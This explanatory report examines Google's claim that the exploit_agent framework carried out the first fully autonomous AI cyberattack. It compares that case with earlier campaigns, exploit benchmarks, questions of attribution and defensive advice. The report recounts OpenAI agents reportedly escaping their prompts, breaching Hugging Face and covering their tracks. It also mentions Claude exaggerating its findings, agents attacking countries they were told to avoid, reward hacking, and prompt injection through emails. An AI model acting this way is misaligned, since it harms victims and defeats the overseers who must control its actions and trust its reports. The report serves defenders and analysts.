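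The reference to a chat may mean that the operator could talk to exploit_agent while it was running. If so, a person could have suggested targets or helped when an exploit failed, even though the framework could continue alone. But the chat could also have been a conversation with an AI coding assistant during setup, which would not be evidence of how the attacks ran.

Most of this work is needed only once, however many websites the framework attacks, but some of it recurs, such as replacing an account that a model's maker has closed. Human time per victim would therefore be a useful measure of autonomy. If an operator spent a month building exploit_agent and an hour a week maintaining it, the time per victim would be very small with hundreds of victims but large with only three. Google has not disclosed how many victims there were.

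### Automated attacks before language models

Otto's headline called the operation "the first fully automated AI cyberattack". The word "AI" is essential to that claim because computer worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, have attacked without human direction since the 1980s. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It broke into each machine, encrypted the files, demanded payment and looked for the next machine by itself.

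WannaCry also relied on an n-day, a flaw Microsoft had patched two months earlier, and it spread among machines without the patch. In one respect it was more automated than exploit_agent is known to have been, because the software did everything from the break-in to the ransom note. But people had found the flaw and written the exploit in advance, and WannaCry could not produce another exploit once owners had installed the patch.

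Computers had also found flaws and written exploits without human help before 2026. In August 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven automated systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own. People were not allowed to help. The winner, Mayhem, did not use a language model, and the programs in the contest had been written for it and were much simpler than a modern web application.

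If Google is right, exploit_agent combined what Mayhem did in a contest with what worms do to real organisations. That would be a substantial achievement, but a narrower one than carrying out the first automated attack.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had claimed a similar first a year earlier. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation that Anthropic had detected that September and attributed with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a small number of cases.

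Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each campaign, for example to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation or decide what data to take. They also had reason to check the results, because Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported login details that didn't work. Anthropic believed this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out "without substantial human intervention".

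That claim differs from Google's because of the word "substantial". The spies gave Claude some supervision in the 2025 campaign, whereas exploit_agent reportedly ran with none, so the campaign doesn't disprove Google's statement. But Claude worked on more stages of the attack than exploit_agent is publicly known to have automated, including moving through victims' networks and sorting stolen data by its value.

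Percentages such as Anthropic's are hard to interpret. If an agent sends 1,000 requests to a victim's server and a person makes five decisions, the agent has taken more than 99% of the actions, but the five decisions may have determined who was attacked and what was stolen.

### The credential theft in under six hours

The September 2026 issue of Google's Threat Tracker described an attack from the second quarter of that year. In less than six hours, a financially motivated attacker used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large-scale operation to steal credentials such as passwords and API keys. CyberInsider reported that the attacker combined an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and prewritten instructions for the agents.

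Accounts of the case differ on how it began. ITPro wrote that the attackers used AI agents to compromise a cloud resource and then to plan, build and carry out the campaign. CyberInsider wrote that the attacker compromised an organisation's cloud infrastructure, but did not mention agents at that stage. If a person did break in first, the automation in this case started roughly where exploit_agent's known automation ended. Automation would then have covered most of an attack across the two cases, but not within a single framework.

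The prewritten instructions also make the human role harder to define. An attacker who specifies in advance what the agents should do at each turn has made many of the decisions, even if the agents then run for six hours without anyone intervening. Whoever ran exploit_agent may also have made many decisions in advance, but Google has not published the tool's instructions in full.

Google itself did not count the six-hour case as fully autonomous. As Riley noted, GTIG wrote in the same September issue that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. It did see a move in that direction. Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley's AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off for Cybercriminals* quoted its finding that attackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions" over the previous quarter. (LLM stands for large language model.)

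The September statement shows that Google had applied a stricter standard than "mostly automated" before it found exploit_agent. But it describes only what GTIG had observed, so some attacker may already have been running such a pipeline, and exploit_agent itself could have been in use by then.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. No outside attacker ordered the breach. Mancini described it as the first case of rogue OpenAI models escaping their human prompts and covering their tracks. Otto wrote that the breach did not appear to be aimed at specific targets.

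People were still involved, since OpenAI had built the agents and was responsible for running them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, later sued the company, accusing it of disregarding public safety and not being open with the public. OpenAI disputed the accusations and pointed to a technical report it had published about the incident.

Of these cases, the Hugging Face breach is the hardest to reconcile with a broad claim that exploit_agent was first. exploit_agent's operator wanted to break into websites and built or obtained software to do it, while nobody wanted the Hugging Face break-in, as the press described it. If autonomy includes the choice to attack, OpenAI's agents were more autonomous than exploit_agent, and they acted months before Google announced its discovery.

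Google's claim survives because it concerns threat actors, the industry's term for people and groups that attack computer systems deliberately. That also explains how Google could write in September, after the Hugging Face breach, that it had seen no fully autonomous pipeline deployed against real targets. Nobody had deployed OpenAI's agents for that purpose. Gizmodo drew the same line in its article on the September report, contrasting "mindless, reward-hacking bots" with human hackers who use AI. (Reward hacking is when an AI system earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend.)

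The distinction is reasonable for a team that tracks attackers. It would matter less to an organisation whose data had been taken, which would have to repair the same damage whether or not anyone intended it.

### Cases that came to light afterwards

Other companies described similar activity within weeks of Google's report. On 24 November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) of Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. They reported campaigns in which attackers used autonomous AI agents to automate intrusions across several platforms. The agents relied on standard tools and left distinctive traces.

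An attack that a company describes in late November may have begun well before Google found exploit_agent, so the order of publication doesn't reliably show which came first. Companies also mean different things by "autonomous". The person who deploys an agent at least decides to start it, and may also approve its riskier steps.

The PaperCut campaign, which hit hundreds of organisations, is another candidate for the first such attack. Riley reported that the attacker is believed to have used language models to build the exploits. From one compromised machine, the campaign took only minutes to gain the powers of a domain administrator, who controls accounts and computers across an organisation's network. Google's quoted claim about exploit_agent covers only the break-in, and this step came after it. But speed alone doesn't show whether the operator approved any of the steps.

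### What evidence would settle the question

Microsoft had better evidence when it investigated a break-in at an internet service provider. Decipher's *The Age of AI Framework Intrusions is Here* (2026) reported that the attacker used the CyberStrikeAI framework, and that Microsoft recovered commands from the attack and when they ran. Within seven minutes of the first recovered command, the attacker had gone from examining a server to searching subscriber records. By 13 minutes, the attack had reached three more servers.

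Much of the work ran in parallel, and the software adjusted and retried failed attempts. A person would struggle to do this by hand so quickly. But Decipher concluded only that the individual steps ran at machine speed and that a human may have guided the operation. Microsoft warned that its timings left out any preparation before the first recorded event, which could have taken an hour or a month.

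Similar records from exploit_agent's server would help a lot in judging how much a person was involved. If exploits repeatedly ran seconds after the framework drafted them, nobody could have reviewed each one. Long gaps would be harder to interpret, because the operator might have been reading the exploit before approving it, or a slow model might have needed the time. Activity that stopped every night and resumed in the morning would point more strongly to a person.

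The server's login records would show whether the operator was connected when the attacks ran. The prompts would be more informative, because they could show which instructions a person typed and which the software generated. Some prompts may have been stored on the server, and the makers of the frontier models may have kept others. The framework's code could show whether it had an approval step, though the operator might have switched it on or off.

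Investigators would also need records from a victim to test Otto's broader claim. These could show whether the same automated session that broke in went on to explore the network and copy data, or whether a person logged in later to do it. Google may already have some of this evidence from Mandiant's investigations.

To prove that exploit_agent was first, investigators would need the date of its earliest unattended attack on a real website and comparable dates from the campaigns that other companies found. Even then, an earlier operator who had secured their server properly might have escaped notice. Vanderlee left room for this when she told Information Age that exploit_agent was the first such attacker GTIG had identified.

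## Whether AI-written exploits work, and how soon after a patch

Nothing published so far links a particular break-in to an exploit that exploit_agent wrote. The stolen data on its server could have come from the operator's other tools. Apart from Vanderlee's ambiguous remark about unauthorised access, the subheading of Otto's article comes closest to claiming success. It attributes to Google the view that such tools "succeed on their own", which could mean that they break into real networks or only that they finish their tasks without help.

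Two other cases provide better evidence, though neither is known to involve exploit_agent. Between August and October 2026, attackers and researchers rushed to exploit newly disclosed flaws in PHP and in PaperCut's print management software, and security companies recorded much of what happened.

An exploit that takes over a researcher's test machine may fail on a customer's server with different settings. Even if it works there, the intruder may find nothing worth stealing.

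### PHP: hundreds of exploits, most of them useless

PHP's maintainers had known about one of the two flaws since 2024, when the project had its first outside security audit in several years. The PHP Foundation said work on the flaw stalled and restarted for months because engineers feared a fix would break other people's software, and nobody knew how to use the flaw to run code on a server (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*).

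Researchers at Calif then worked with an AI model to build exploits that did run code. This is good evidence that a model can help skilled people write a working exploit for a difficult flaw, including one that experts had put aside. It doesn't show how quickly anyone can turn a patch into an exploit, since Calif's work came before the patch.

The maintainers released the fixes on 21 October 2026. They had planned a coordinated announcement, but details leaked first, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reported that several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws by then. Amazon recorded an attempt on 17 October but couldn't tell whether it would have worked against real systems, according to *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid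 AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the patch. Otto wrote that most of them did not work and that AI had probably generated them. Language models evidently make it very easy to produce something that looks like an exploit. But published code is a poor sample of what attackers can do, because people post exploits for many reasons, including attention, and someone with a working one may prefer to keep it private.

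A batch of exploits can also be dangerous even if most of them fail. If 300 exploits appeared and 290 were useless, ten would still work, and an attacker needs only one because code is easy to copy. The useless ones slow attackers down a little, since somebody has to test them, but they slow defenders down too.

By 30 October, a wave of mass website hacks had been "largely averted", according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security*. Faulty exploits may be part of the reason. Another part is that companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on the day of the patch, as Greig reported. Nobody has published a reliable count of the organisations that attackers broke into. An early report of attacks from the security company watchTowr, cited by Alspach, did not include one.

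### PaperCut: a working exploit within a day

Universities, companies and governments use PaperCut's software to track printing and charge for it. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in the software before PaperCut had a patch. The security company Huntress reports in *PaperCut Actively Exploited* (2026) that an intruder got into one of its customers' machines on 26 August, spent less than two minutes there and mostly collected information about the machine.

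PaperCut published an urgent advisory and its first emergency patches the next day. Greig (2026) reported in *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* that the company had reproduced the problem with help from a university customer's security team. The advisory initially left out the technical details of the attack, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026).

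Leaving them out caused little delay. Riley, summarising Google's November report, wrote that Huntress and other researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure. Huntress confirmed on its own page that it had reproduced the whole attack against a standard PaperCut installation, but did not mention using a language model. It had also recovered traces of real attacks from its customers' machines, which gave it an advantage over someone working only from a patch.

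The campaign that GreyNoise tracked began four days after the advisory. GreyNoise runs a network of sensors that attract attackers, and it reconstructed the operation almost minute by minute. The attacker used Codex, OpenAI's software for running coding agents, with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek instead of one from OpenAI.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker set up a workspace and downloaded PaperCut's advisory and copies of the software from before and after the patch |
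| 31 August, 16:04 | The software asked the attacker for permission to continue |
| 31 August, 18:39 | The attacker broke into a real organisation's server for the first time, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | The attacker had full control of that organisation's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign began, reaching 78 organisations in its first hour |
| 1 September, 23:12 | The day's last break-in brought the total to more than 223 systems |
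| 2 September, 15:45 | The last break-in of the campaign's final recorded day |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to a first victim in under four hours. For most of the four days between the advisory and the first attack, the attacker had not visibly started work. If the same work had begun on the evening of 27 August, the first victim could have lost control of its server that night. Counting the days from advisory to first attack can therefore make exploit writing look slower than it was.

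The four-hour figure has its own weaknesses. The attacker may have prepared on another machine, and GreyNoise had seen attacks on other companies' products from the same internet address since early July. The attacker also searched the internet for published exploits, so the agents may have needed more than the patch.

### How far the PaperCut attacker got

GreyNoise counted 440 compromised PaperCut systems and could identify 395 of the organisations they belonged to. The attacker collected login details from 280 of those systems and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. The exploit plainly worked, but the later stages of the attack succeeded much less often, partly because the attacker did not follow up on every break-in. The fastest network takeover took five minutes and the slowest took 144.

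These figures aren't enough to calculate the exploit's success rate. The attacker's target list contained 1,005 addresses at one point on the first day, but the attacker revised it several times, and GreyNoise did not publish a final number of attempts. Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests to a website, blocked at least one attempt.

The agents also attacked systems in countries the operator had told them to avoid. The operator had listed 28 such countries, and GreyNoise's table of victims shows 20 systems in eight of them, including nine systems in South Africa. GreyNoise did not know why the agents attacked these systems.

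The exploits needed repeated repair. The attacker built a test network with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut, and tried the exploits there and on servers in Africa before the main campaign. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files the company recovered from exposed infrastructure used in attacks on the same flaws. The files record failures, code changes, many retries and times when the user interrupted the agents. GreyNoise reports that the software found and fixed a bug by itself on 1 September, midway through the campaign.

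### Why the two cases differ

Much of the contrast comes from what people counted. The PHP figure covers everything that strangers chose to publish, including code they may never have run. The PaperCut accounts cover security companies and one persistent attacker, all of whom tested their work against real copies of the program. A model that gets an exploit right only on the tenth attempt would look far more capable if no one published the nine failures.

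The flaws were probably not equally hard either. One of PaperCut's was a mistake in how the program checked permissions, which language models are fairly good at spotting, as GTIG argued in May. PHP's maintainers, however, had not found a way to turn their flaw into a working attack in two years.

Victims' ability to patch also mattered, because a mediocre exploit can do more harm while many targets are unpatched than an excellent one can after everyone has updated. Huntress found that 47% of the roughly 2,500 PaperCut installations it tracks were running versions so old that no patch existed for them. Owners of somewhat newer versions had to keep up with three emergency patches between 27 August and 1 September, followed by regular updates on 10 September.

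exploit_agent could resemble either case. The press accounts don't report how often it had to try again, or whether it could recognise a failure. If it fired off its first draft and moved on, the PHP exploits are the better guide to its results. If it kept correcting itself, the PaperCut campaign is.

### Success rates and costs in controlled tests

After the PaperCut attacks, the experienced team at watchTowr wrote that "exploitation timelines have never felt shorter", but this is an impression. Researchers can test more rigorously whether AI-written exploits work by choosing a set of disclosed flaws in advance, giving them all to an AI system and counting both successes and failures.

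*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu, Gupta and Kang, 2024) describes an early test of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4. ("One-day" is another name for an n-day.) Given the public descriptions of 15 disclosed flaws, the agent exploited 87% of them within five attempts each. Without the descriptions, it exploited 7%. The researchers estimated the cost at $8.80 per successful exploit. The gap supports the idea that knowing where to look helps a great deal, although 15 flaws is a very small sample.

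Harder tests produced lower scores. *CVE-Bench* (2025), by Zhu, Kellermann, Bowman and colleagues, tested agents on 40 critical flaws in working copies of web applications, the broad category of software that exploit_agent targeted. The best agent exploited up to 13% of the flaws. The two teams used different flaws and definitions of success, so the drop from 87% doesn't mean that AI had become worse at hacking in a year.

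Ullah, Balasubramanian, Guo and colleagues tested a much larger sample in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025). A CVE entry is a listing in the main public catalogue of software flaws. Their multi-agent framework rebuilt the vulnerable software, wrote an exploit and checked that it worked. It succeeded on 428 of 841 recently disclosed flaws (51%), at an average cost of $2.77 per flaw attempted, or about $2,300 in total. Many of the exploits would be of no use to a criminal, since the sample included obscure programs and flaws that do little damage.

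All three results are out of date, because the models behind them are far weaker than today's. In April 2026 Anthropic published a more recent comparison in its assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that it did not release to the general public. Mythos Preview produced working exploits for a set of patched flaws in the Firefox browser 181 times, while an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had done so only twice in several hundred attempts. The test left out some of the defences that real Firefox users have, so the exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary person's computer.

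Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most web servers. The model selected 40 as potentially exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. One exploit took less than a day and cost under $2,000. That is far more than $2.77, but these targets were much harder, and a criminal group that expected to profit could easily afford it.

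In controlled tests, researchers give the agent software they know is vulnerable, but an attacker has to find a vulnerable machine. Unit 42 described an agent, running on a DeepSeek model, that searched on 7 May 2026 for installations of Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The agent had downloaded a published exploit, so it did not need to write one. It found 84 installations and identified one as vulnerable, but the attack failed because the owner had not switched on the settings that the exploit required.

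Unit 42 recovered no instructions from the operator after the initial task, so the agent seems to have made these attempts alone. Deepwatch reported that the attacker then took over manually, used information the AI had gathered, and stole data by attacking other products. A test of exploit writing would not have shown that the agent failed or that it was still useful to the attacker.

### What zero-day counts leave out

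Google's count of exploited zero-days doubled to 22 in August 2026, from a monthly rate of 11 earlier in the year. The increase is notable, but a single month can be unusual, and the figures depend on what investigators discover. In its review of 2025, Google warned that its numbers might change as past incidents came to light and might not include all exploitation.

A larger problem is that these counts leave out attacks on flaws that vendors had already patched. The total would rise by one if a spy used one unknown flaw against one embassy, but would not change if a framework used 20 patched flaws to break into 10,000 websites.

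The PaperCut case shows how many attacks a zero-day count can leave out. Its two flaws count as zero-days because attackers were using them by 26 August, the day before the first patches. Huntress knew of only two affected customers when it first published its findings. The count doesn't reflect the hundreds of organisations on GreyNoise's list, which were compromised days later, after PaperCut had begun releasing patches.

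The time between a patch and the first known attack is a more useful measure for patched flaws. Mandiant reported in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that this time averaged 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. In 2023 Mandiant tracked 41 flaws that attackers first exploited after the patch came out, five of them within a day and 12 within a week.

Those attacks came before AI agents could reliably write exploits, so an exploit within a day of a patch is not by itself a sign of AI. People could already write one that quickly when a flaw was valuable enough to justify the effort. The Mandiant figures measure the time from the patch to the first attack that somebody noticed, so they include time when attackers were busy with something else, as the PaperCut attacker may have been for four days. If AI means exploits now take much less effort to write, the clearest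 sign would be quick attacks on the many patched flaws that attackers used to ignore.

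## What the Russian-language comments show about the operator

exploit_agent's configuration file, which holds the settings that a program reads when it starts, contained comments in Russian. A comment is text that the program skips, which programmers write for whoever opens the file next. These comments are the main public clue to the operator's identity. They make it likely that someone who built or used the framework knew Russian, but they don't reveal where that person lived or whom they worked for. Google named no group or government.

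### The published fragments

Journalists have published two short fragments of the comments, both in English. Riley quoted the instruction "right here, not in the chat", and Markovic's article included a label that described the API keys as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". Otto's paraphrase combined the two, so both may come from the same comment.

None of the three mentioned any other Russian document, such as a manual, a prompt or a record of a conversation. But Otto mentioned Russian-language comments "in the operation's code" and gave the configuration file as one example, so Google may have found more than the press quoted. Florian Bayard, in the 01net article that Le Fil IA summarised (2026), wrote that the tool's configuration was in Russian but gave no other examples.

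Even a few words of the original would help, because a Russian reader would notice details that are lost in the translation. Russian commands have a familiar form, which a note to a friend would normally use, and a formal one, which is more usual in instructions for customers, although a writer can avoid the choice by using an infinitive. Slang and spelling mistakes might also reveal something about the writer.

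### Who could have written the comments

The simplest explanation is that the operator speaks Russian and wrote the comments as reminders or for a colleague, since people tend to write notes in the language they find easiest. This doesn't narrow down the operator's identity much, because millions of people in Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine, Israel and Germany use Russian every day, and any of them could run a server in another country.

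The operator may also have got the framework from someone else. Attackers routinely mix other people's code with their own. CloudSEK's *Access for Sale* describes the toolkit of a Russian-speaking access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells access to them. The broker had an unmodified copy of public attack code, a public collection of vulnerability checks with more than 100 additions, and a modified scanning script in Russian. An investigator who opened only one of these could easily have misjudged who wrote the others.

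The label in exploit_agent's file includes the framework's name, so its writer was commenting on this framework rather than on an unrelated program that the operator later reused. But a Russian-speaking developer could have sold or given away the whole framework, comments included. The operator would then have needed only a translation tool or enough Russian to follow the setup instructions.

A language model could also have written the comments. Programmers often ask coding assistants to write whole files, and an assistant normally writes in the language of the request. An assistant might write "Right here, not in the chat" to stop a user from pasting secret keys into the conversation. If a model wrote the comments, their wording would be weak evidence of the user's background, but it would still suggest that the user typed requests in Russian.

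Anyone can copy or fake a single comment in seconds, but a forger would struggle to keep a whole team's working notes consistent. VMRay's *Execution Level Analysis of a Russian Speaking Multi Operator Intrusion Campaign* describes a control panel that several attackers shared. Most of its interface was in Russian, and it included an explicit instruction to write in Russian. The attackers also had discussion threads and a library of articles about their own methods. As far as the press accounts show, Google has published nothing comparable from exploit_agent's server.

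### False clues in earlier attacks

In February 2018, malware later named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, during the opening ceremony. It knocked out Wi-Fi and the Games' website, leaving some spectators unable to print their tickets. Analysts soon noticed similarities to the tools of North Korean and Chinese groups. Most strikingly, the malware contained a hidden record of the software used to build it, and this record exactly matched one in malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group.

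Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky found that that record did not match the rest of the program. Someone had copied it from the older malware. In October 2020 the United States charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over a series of attacks that included this one.

Attackers have also planted false clues in Russian. In 2017 analysts at the defence company BAE Systems examined malware that they linked to Lazarus and found Russian commands written in Latin letters. A native speaker would have been unlikely to use some of the words, so the analysts concluded that the Russian was a decoy. Language models now write fluent Russian, so a forger today would be much less likely to make such mistakes.

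Configuration files can also contain deliberately misleading text. Google published one from malware called STOCKSTAY, which listed the addresses of cryptocurrency exchanges and had a false description that included advice on update intervals and a promise of future colour themes. The attackers apparently wanted the file to look like part of an ordinary program, rather than like the work of another country's hackers.

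No public evidence suggests that anyone planted the comments on exploit_agent's server. A false clue works only if an investigator finds it, and the operator seems to have left the server open by mistake. The comments also had a practical use. Still, a forger could easily have added them. Kaspersky exposed the forged clue in the Olympic Destroyer malware only because it could check the clue against the rest of the program, and nobody outside Google can make that check with two translated fragments.

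### What the targets and tools add

Google's other evidence about the operator is mainly the apparent interest in French websites, the stolen data and the script for removing rivals' webshells. A financial motive would explain all three. A criminal could sell the data, demand payment for not publishing it, or sell access to the websites. Buyers pay more for access that nobody else has, so someone selling it has a good reason to remove rivals' webshells.

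The broker that CloudSEK investigated worked in a similar way to exploit_agent's operator. The broker followed newly disclosed flaws, quickly added them to the toolkit, and had begun using an autonomous AI agent for penetration testing. It is therefore plausible that a criminal business was behind exploit_agent, but no public evidence connects the broker to exploit_agent's operator.

A spy could leave the same traces. Newspapers know the names of confidential sources, and universities hold unpublished research and the correspondence of people who advise governments. Spies also have reason to remove careless rival hackers. A propagandist might want to control a French news site to publish a false story under a trusted name.

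Entertainment websites are less likely targets for espionage or propaganda, unless the operator was attacking every unpatched copy of a program. The operator could also have had more than one motive, such as selling ordinary data while passing anything politically useful to a government. The type of data on the server, and whether anyone had offered it for sale, would be better evidence of the motive than the targets' nationality.

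The French targets also add little to the evidence from the comments, because an attacker from almost anywhere, including France, might choose French websites. Many Russian-speaking criminals avoid victims in Russia and neighbouring countries, where the police are more likely to tolerate them if they attack only foreigners. A list of excluded countries, like the one GreyNoise found in the PaperCut campaign, could therefore have been evidence of a Russian-speaking operator, but the press accounts of exploit_agent mention no such list.

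### What "pilot" and "chat" may mean

The word "pilot" suggests a trial, although this is an inference from one translated label. The operator may have wanted to see whether exploit_agent worked before using it more widely. The unsecured server would fit an early and rather careless project. The operator may also have labelled the keys to keep the trial's costs separate from those of other work.

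A trial can still harm real organisations, and this operator already had data from some. The "pilot" label in the framework's settings may also have been out of date when Google found it, since programmers often forget to update comments when a framework moves from testing to daily use.

The mention of a chat is even harder to interpret. It could refer to a chat window in exploit_agent itself, which would not be unusual, since the attackers' control panel in VMRay's report had a feature called "Agent Chat". It could also refer to a group chat, where the writer was telling colleagues not to post the keys in front of everyone. That would mean a team ran exploit_agent. The published fragments are compatible with both the single operator Markovic and Riley described and the "hackers" in many headlines.

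More experienced attackers would probably secure the server and delete the comments. According to Markovic, GTIG said that today's agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and expects them to become stealthier, so investigators may find fewer clues like these in future.

### How headlines described the operator

Google's November report did not link exploit_agent to any country, although it connected another, unfinished attack framework to a China-linked group and, as Riley reported, a set of fake recruiter profiles to a suspected North Korean group. This suggests that Google's evidence on exploit_agent was weaker or that Google chose not to publish it.

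The headline on Otto's article attributed the attack to "Russian-speaking hackers". Otto explained that this was based on the comments and that Google had not named a group or state. The phrase is reasonable shorthand, but it goes further than the evidence, because the attackers could have acquired the framework from a Russian speaker without speaking Russian themselves.

The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* also stated as fact that Russian-speaking hackers had developed the tool. It then discussed recent technology outages in the United States and Europe, which an executive at the security company Check Point suspected might be cyberattacks. The article gave no evidence linking the outages to exploit_agent, though a hurried reader could easily assume a link.

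Stevenson (2026) went furthest beyond the evidence in *Google says Russian AI bots carried out first fully automatic cyberattack*, published by the American outlet Human Events. The headline calls the AI Russian, although Google has not publicly identified the models or their origin. Human Events also labelled the article's picture "Google, Putin", even though Google had not connected the operation to the Russian government.

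The Russian newspaper Kommersant was more careful. The headline of its *Politico* (2026), an account of the American outlet's story, used *russkoyazychnye* ("Russian-speaking") rather than *rossiyskie*, which describes people and things from Russia.

French coverage varied too. Bayard wrote that the criminals might come from Russia, but immediately added that Google had not attributed the operation to any criminal group or state. Loupia's summary on Clubic mentioned no nationality. *Un seuil important a été dépassé* (Leclerc, 2026) made a different mistake on 3 December. Its headline described an AI that hackers had "abandoned" and that was targeting French sites by itself. Google described a server that its owner had failed to secure, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that the operator had abandoned exploit_agent and left it running.

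### Google and the French authorities since the report

By early December 2026, Google appeared to have said nothing more publicly about the operator's identity. No French authority appeared to have commented on exploit_agent either, despite the apparent interest in French websites.

A few Russian-language comments in a configuration file would be far too little evidence for a formal accusation of state hacking like the one France made in July 2026. France blamed a unit of the FSB, Russia's security service, for more than a decade of spying on French military, diplomatic and judicial targets. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Opération Turla*, reported that France made the accusation in a joint declaration with the European Union. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, and COMCYBER, the military's cyber command, were among the bodies that published a supporting document, a kind of document Baba Aissa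 called rare.

The silence over exploit_agent is weak evidence of who was responsible, because Google had announced the discovery less than three weeks earlier. French officials may also be dealing with victims privately. European data protection law requires organisations to report many breaches of personal data to a regulator within 72 hours of learning about them, but the regulator doesn't have to publish those reports.

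## What defenders can do when exploits follow patches within days

A newspaper can protect its website from exploit_agent by installing patches, even if it doesn't know who ran the framework, because the exploits should fail on patched software. Google and government agencies in Britain and the United States differ on what else to do when attackers need only days or hours to write an exploit. Google urges defenders to let AI agents run more of the defence, while the agencies put more weight on applying familiar measures faster.

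### The case for AI-run defence

Google argues that people respond too slowly. Software can attack at three on a Sunday morning, when the only person with authority to shut down the affected machine is asleep. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, wrote that an alert may come within seconds, but "the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour" (quoted in Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*).

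Google also sells defences against such attacks. Its statement of 16 November promoted Google AI Threat Defense, a package built on Gemini. The package includes CodeMender, an agent that writes patches, and tools from Wiz, Google's cloud security business, that simulate attacks to find which weaknesses an intruder could use. Mandiant supplies plans for responding to a surge of urgent flaws. Support from organisations with nothing to sell is stronger evidence for Google's argument than its own statements, though its commercial interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

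*Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written jointly by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), discusses how AI could help defenders harden their systems and detect threats. On 5 December, the FBI recommended in *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) that organisations set up their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the activity afterwards. ("Super intelligence" is the US agencies' current term for AI.) This kind of automation doesn't need a language model. For example, an ordinary rule can lock an account that logs in from two continents less than a minute apart.

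CodeMender mostly helps the people who maintain a program. A school that runs somebody else's software still has to wait for the vendor's patch and install it. If AI finds and fixes a flaw before the software is released, attackers have no patch to work from, but each fix after release gives a framework like exploit_agent a new patch to analyze.

Defenders also have more to lose from an agent's mistakes. An attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to the next victim, but if a hospital's agent mistakes a nurse's late login for an intrusion and shuts down the records system, patients may suffer. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically*, Dave Chismon wrote that defenders can still do a lot with AI but can't use it in the same way as attackers. He quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that "all defensive problems are political problems".

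Google's advice is more cautious than its advertising. In guidance on using agents to manage vulnerabilities, summarised by SecurityBrief Asia, Mandiant urges companies to put limits on the agents before giving them access to code or sensitive data. Google has also recommended monitoring agents while they run and having people lead the assessment of who might attack a system and how.

The FBI warned that attackers can trick an AI tool by hiding instructions in an email or invoice that it reads. Agents that investigate attacks are exposed to this risk because they have to read text that attackers wrote. The FBI advised organisations not to let such tools change records or system settings unless a person approves.

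### The case for familiar measures

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued its own alert on 30 November, after responding to numerous incidents at government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), CISA wrote that the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not attackers' methods or the vulnerabilities they target. It recommended prompt patching, fewer systems on the internet, stronger login checks and minimal permissions for each account. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel promoted Countershift, the bureau's six-step approach to making organisations more resilient, a day after CISA's alert.

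Britain's NCSC had reached a similar view on 24 November. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but none that exploited a new kind of weakness. The NCSC said that established practices still work but leave less room for error. It does think the threat has changed, since it titled a later post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

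On 30 October, before it announced exploit_agent, Google also published a post with Mandiant advising organisations facing ARTEX and similar frameworks on how to remove weaknesses and repair damage. CISA lists the post among the resources it urges defenders to review, but states that it endorses no company.

The weakness of this approach is that many organisations still don't follow it, even though agencies have given much the same advice for years. These organisations may soon have more patching to do. The Record reported that the NCSC's Ollie Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI exposes flaws that have been in code for decades.

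Easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit raised similar fears when they became widely available in the 2000s, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank. Attackers used the tools, but defenders also made them part of routine security testing. The commentary predicts that the same will happen with AI, after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

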